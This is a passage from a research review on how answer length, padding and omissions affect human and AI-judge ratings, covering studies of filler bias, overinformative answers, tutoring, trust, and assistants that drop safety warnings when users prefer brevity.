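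A judge that looks only at length will prefer the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one that looks at content will prefer it only in the truncation pairs, where the extra text is useful. In the table, the expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A score of zero means no overall preference.

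| Judge | Expansion score | Complete answer preferred to truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges recognised the complete answers, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly preferred answers with filler. With only 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are too close to zero to show a preference either way. These models are fairly old, and current ones may behave differently.

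When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step and score five criteria before choosing, GPT-4o's expansion score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, and a judge scoring those qualities may count filler toward them. Human raters who score similar criteria before giving an overall verdict could do the same, though this experiment can't show whether they do.

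No published study appears to have had people judge both kinds of pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues covered only expansions, and their additions included some useful detail. The design would be easy to copy, with a few improvements. In 16 of Soumik's 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so someone should check the texts before raters see them. The cuts should also be smaller, because noticing that one sentence is missing takes more careful reading than noticing that an answer has lost more than half its text.

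For the question about boiling an egg, the original answer could give the boiling time and then the advice about cold water. One group of raters would compare it with a version that repeats the boiling time, and another group with a version that leaves out the advice. Raters who care about content should choose the original in both comparisons. Raters who are impressed by length would choose the longer answer, which is the repetitive version in the first comparison and the original in the second. If the comparisons covered enough questions, the gap between the two groups' results would show how much useful content matters once length is taken into account.

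### When raters punish length

The human experiments used very different questions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Bharadwaj and colleagues' workers preferred short answers to single-sentence questions from the public, while Yang and colleagues' lawyers preferred long professional documents, where leaving out an edge case can be a serious fault. The added text also differed, since the workers mostly saw more words for the same points and the lawyers probably saw more points.

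Several results from other studies fit this explanation. Raters in these studies may have been penalizing what the extra length contained rather than the length itself. The crowd workers who often cited conciseness in rating WebGPT's answers were reading replies to requests for simple explanations. Hosking and colleagues' raters favoured longer answers only until repetition became common. In *PARIKSHA*, the preference for longer answers weakened when the difference in length passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models wrote poorly in some of the languages.

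The physicians in CQA-Eval are a partial exception, since they rated the longer answers as more relevant. This may be because patients often raise several concerns at once, and a short reply can easily miss one.

Borisov and colleagues tried to identify in advance the prompts for which extra length is unwelcome. Their benchmark has 304 prompts of three types:

- messages too vague to answer, such as "help", which call for a short question in return
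- factual questions with one fixed answer, such as the capital of Australia
- requests for a single line of code

One benchmark includes, for each prompt, the shortest answer that is still correct and clear, and counts how many characters a model's answer has beyond that. Its paper cites earlier research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and more complex ones only when the event called for them. But the benchmark has no human ratings of the models' answers, so it doesn't measure how much readers mind the extra length.

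The count also gives every extra character the same weight. If the minimal answer about the egg is "Ten minutes", then the advice about cold water counts as excess just as the protein figure does, and adds more to the count because it is longer. But a cook who has just overcooked a batch of eggs would find that advice useful. Raters can have good reasons to prefer a longer answer even when the question has a short, fixed one.

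## Whether the added content that raters reward helps the reader

A rater who rewards the advice about cold water is predicting that it will help the cook. Raters can agree and still be wrong, so researchers have to test such predictions on readers, for example by checking whether those readers understood the answer or made a better decision because of it.

### What people add to a plain "no"

Grice tied the right amount of information to the purpose of the exchange, so an addition is useful if it serves that purpose. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people follow this principle when they answer questions. In one item, the participant works in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" The core answer is "no", and anything more is an addition.

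In the first experiment, 158 people each typed replies to four questions from a set of 30. Every item included a best substitute (the iced coffee), a similar but less suitable option (the soda) and an unrelated one (the wine). People offered only the best substitute in 52% of replies. In 18%, they mentioned the similar option, either alone or with the best one. They offered no options in 20% and listed all of them in 10%. Hardly anyone offered only the unrelated option.

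A second experiment, with 119 people, kept the list of options the same but changed the asker's situation. People offered different options depending on what the asker was trying to do. The value of the protein figure in the egg reply also depends on the asker's goal.

In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) asked 50 people why such a reply was reasonable. Of the explanations, 43% mentioned what the asker wanted, and another 20% mentioned a feature that mattered for that purpose, such as being cold and non-alcoholic. Only 21% appealed to general similarity.

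Both papers build on a theory that treats the asker as someone with a decision to make. In simplified form:

value of an addition = value of the asker's choice with it − value of the asker's choice without it − cost of reading it

Suppose the customer would leave after a plain "no", which is worth 0. Iced coffee would be worth 7 to them, soda 4 and wine 0, and each option they hear about subtracts 1. Mentioning only the iced coffee is worth 6, and mentioning only the soda is worth 3. Listing all three is worth 4, because the customer still picks the iced coffee but has to listen to two more options. The soda is therefore useful if it is the only option mentioned but padding if the answer also mentions the iced coffee, so a rater can't always classify a sentence without considering the rest of the answer.

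These experiments show what people think an asker wants, which may not be what the asker wants. No customer rated the replies. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have kept their lists short to save effort, because copying was disabled and they had to type everything.

The language models of the time were less selective than people. In the second experiment, GPT-3 listed every option in 42% of its replies, compared with 3% for people. After seeing one example of a good reply, it never listed every option, and it offered only the best substitute in 54% of replies, compared with 33% for people. Explaining the reasoning without giving an example reply helped much less.

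In the 2025 study, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke reused the first experiment's items to test GPT-4o-mini. Its replies were closer to people's when the researchers split the task into steps, such as working out the asker's likely goals and rating each option against them, than when they described the same reasoning in a single prompt. That model is also old now. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 25 newer models and found that they adjusted to context less consistently than people did, but they were interpreting "if" sentences, not choosing what to add.

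### Whether people know what will help them

Raters might do better when they need the answer themselves. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, with 126 people and 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, language models wrote two step-by-step plans for answering it. Users picked the plan they expected to help them more, then followed one of the two, chosen at random, with a calculator or a search tool. The researchers adjusted for differences in skill and counted a plan as more helpful if people solved the question more accurately and quickly with it.

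The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. These figures may be low partly because each plan had only about seven users, which makes it hard to tell which plan in a pair was more helpful. In a second comparison that avoids this problem, users did about as well when they happened to get the plan they had rejected as when they got the one they had chosen.

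These users tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and fewer words. Shorter plans helped on the trivia questions, but length made no detectable difference on the maths questions. On one maths question, every user chose a tidy-looking plan that led to a wrong result over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the answer. They may have done so because they disliked padding.

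Six reward models did little better, picking the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time. They matched users' preferences slightly more often, 53% to 67% of the time. Balepur and colleagues conclude that developers should collect evidence of what people achieve with an answer. They tested plans written to leave out the solution, and answers that state the facts may be easier to judge.

### Length and understanding

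Students' replies to an AI tutor show whether its explanations worked. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from an undergraduate course on artificial intelligence. It examined 1,718 moments when a student was still confused after a reply, looking at the tutor's next reply and the student's response. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels for confusion and understanding agreed closely with those of two people on a sample.

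Each extra 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student's next message showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds that it showed renewed confusion. Students showed understanding in only 11.7% of cases, so a 20% drop in the odds would lower that figure by about two percentage points, to 9.6%. The difference was larger between the shortest quarter of replies, after which 16.2% of students' messages showed understanding, and the longest quarter, after which 6.1% did.

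Students showed understanding after 21.1% of replies with concrete elaboration (an analogy, comparison or example) and 11.2% of replies without it. After adjusting for length, concrete elaboration was associated with roughly double the odds of understanding. If the associations of understanding with elaboration and with length were both causal, an example could take up about 300 words before its length cancelled out its benefit. However, only 90 replies contained concrete elaboration, and the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.25 to 3.5 times as high as without it.

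Nobody varied the length of the replies experimentally, so the results may not be causal. A student with a harder problem is likely to get a longer reply and also to stay confused. The measure of understanding is loose too. It counts students who moved to a new topic without expressing confusion, though they may have given up, and leaves out students who asked a further question out of interest without saying that they had understood.

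A much larger study found a different pattern. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) searched more than 84,000 conversations about money and health, nearly all with ChatGPT, for users who repeated or rephrased an earlier request or said they didn't understand a reply. Users repeated or rephrased requests less often when replies were longer. The odds ratio was 0.997 per word in both subjects, so the odds were about a quarter lower for each extra 100 words.

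For users who said they were confused by a reply about money, the effect of length depended on the reply's density, which the researchers measured as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. Longer replies went with less confusion when density was low and more confusion when it was high.

The two studies' results may differ because their readers were at different stages. The students had already failed to follow one explanation and then received replies that averaged 442 words. Many of the people asking about money or health were asking for the first time, and a reply that was too brief would have given them a reason to ask again. Repeating a request is also an imperfect sign of difficulty, since someone may want a second version. Neither study supports a fixed word limit, but the tutoring results give raters a reason to check whether extra words contain an example or only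 more explanation.

### Length and trust

Extra explanation can also change how much readers believe an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by varying the length of explanations. They took language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and had the models write nine explanations for each answer, combining three levels of certainty (low, medium and high) with three lengths. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", with a median of 9 words. The middle length had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the longest had medians of 64 to 115.

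In this experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions, with one explanation per question, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They were more confident after short explanations than after the bare phrase, and most confident after long ones. The answer was the same at every length, so the added text did not make it more likely to be right.

The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones either. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, too small a gap to show that the long explanations did harm. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 or higher in the first experiment, so they contained information about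 reliability that readers weren't getting.

This matters for rating because many raters also lack the knowledge to check an answer. If a longer explanation makes them more confident in the answer, they may score it higher for correctness, and separating the criteria on the form won't prevent that. Raters need a reliable source to check the claims against.

Explanations are more useful when readers can check the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI's suggested answers. People who saw only the suggested answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. An LSAT question contains what the reader needs to judge an argument, whereas an explanation of a trivia answer may rest on facts the reader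 doesn't know. Even with the explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes.

Readers may catch errors best in explanations of medium length, though the evidence is thin. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge explanations of 42 to 150 words written by GPT-5. When the conclusion was wrong, people spotted it an estimated 25% of the time in short explanations, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. But there were only seven wrong explanations across all three lengths, so one or two obvious errors could have produced the higher rate for medium ones.

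### What short answers leave out

Rewarding brevity in response carries a different risk. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) studied assistants that save notes about their users and apply them to later questions. The study covers 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. Each has two or three critical items, which could change the decision or protect the user, and two or three optional items, which are accurate but safe to drop.

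In one case, a user with an attached garage has lost power in a storm and asks where to put a petrol generator out of the rain. The critical items are that the generator must never run in a garage or indoors, because of carbon monoxide, and must stand away from doors, windows and vents. With no note about the user's preferences, one model wrote 333 words and began with the warning about the garage. When given the note "Prefers short, simple answers", it wrote 23 words, recommending a covered porch at least 20 feet from the house and garage. The shorter answer included the safe distance but did not mention carbon monoxide.

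Across five models, that one note raised the share of answers missing at least one critical item from 4–16% to 12–64%. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Cahyono also compared which items the models kept. The table combines notes saying that the user prefers short answers, that the user is anxious and bad with numbers, or both. Each cell gives the figure without such a note, then the figure with one.

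| Model | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 162 → 108 | 97% → 94% | 47% → 40% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 279 → 146 | 98% → 94% | 58% → 41% |

When cutting content, every model preserved critical items better than optional ones. With a note, answers were 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical item, mostly because they were shorter. Compared with answers of the same length, they were only 3 points more likely to miss one. Gemini and DeepSeek were the exceptions, with clear gaps of 10 and 6 points that length did not explain.

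A rater who scored answers only on padding would approve of most of these cuts. The Gemini answers lost about half of their optional items and most of their words, and the rater could not tell from the remaining text that a warning had been removed.

The study doesn't show that the omissions hurt anyone. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, two more judged the answers, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects. Another language model played the user and made a plan from each answer. Of its plans, 20% were harmful or uninformed without a note and 22% with the preference for short answers, but the difference could be chance. That model could also fill gaps in the answers from its own knowledge, which a person who has never heard that generators produce carbon monoxide could not do.

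### What this means for rating instructions

Raters need to know who is asking and why. For the generator question, the instructions should mention the attached garage, because it makes a warning that might otherwise look like a lecture essential. For the egg question, they should say whether the asker is a cook or an athlete. Saying what the asker already knows also helps, since a definition that a beginner needs is padding to an expert.

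Researchers often don't know who asked a question or why, especially when the questions come from old chat logs. Sometimes the question itself is enough to infer the purpose, as a request for iced tea suggests that the user wants a cold drink without alcohol. Otherwise, raters can write down the purpose they assume before they score the answer. If one rater assumed the user was a cook and another assumed an athlete, researchers will know that the two disagree about the value of a protein figure because they pictured different users. Where possible, it is better to ask users what they want when they submit the question.

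Raters should score missing content separately from padding. Before reading an answer, they should list what this asker must be told, so that a fluent answer doesn't persuade them that it is complete. Making a similar list first helped the models in Cahyono's study. In a harder version of the test, where the user was anxious, preferred brevity and asked the model to keep it simple, DeepSeek missed a critical item in 47% of answers. Telling the model never to leave out important information, and to admit when details were missing, lowered this to 31%. Having it first list the points the user had to know, without seeing the notes about the user's preferences, lowered it to 19%. The other four models also improved when they made the list first.

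The two scores should stay separate, so that an answer that rambles can't get the same mark as one that omits the carbon monoxide warning. Missing items also need different weights, because omitting that warning could kill someone, while omitting the cold water only leaves an egg yolk slightly grey. If an asker wants a short answer, raters can be stricter about padding without becoming more lenient about critical omissions.

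A project can test its raters' judgement on readers. It could take answers in which raters marked some sentences as padding, then give one group of readers the original answers and another group the same answers without those sentences. Both groups would answer questions about the content or make a decision based on it. If the second group does just as well, the deleted sentences were probably padding. If it does worse, they contained something readers needed.

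Such a test would need about 290 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct decisions from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is too expensive for every answer, but a project could pool readers across many answers and run the test once to find out whether its instructions work.

Giving readers some control may also reduce the guesswork. *ReLay* (2026) compared fixed plain-language summaries written by people with AI summaries that 50 readers could shape by asking questions. The AI summaries averaged 285 words, against 398 for the fixed ones, and readers understood more with the interactive version. The shorter text may not have been the cause, since readers could also ask questions. But readers who sent more messages did not benefit more.
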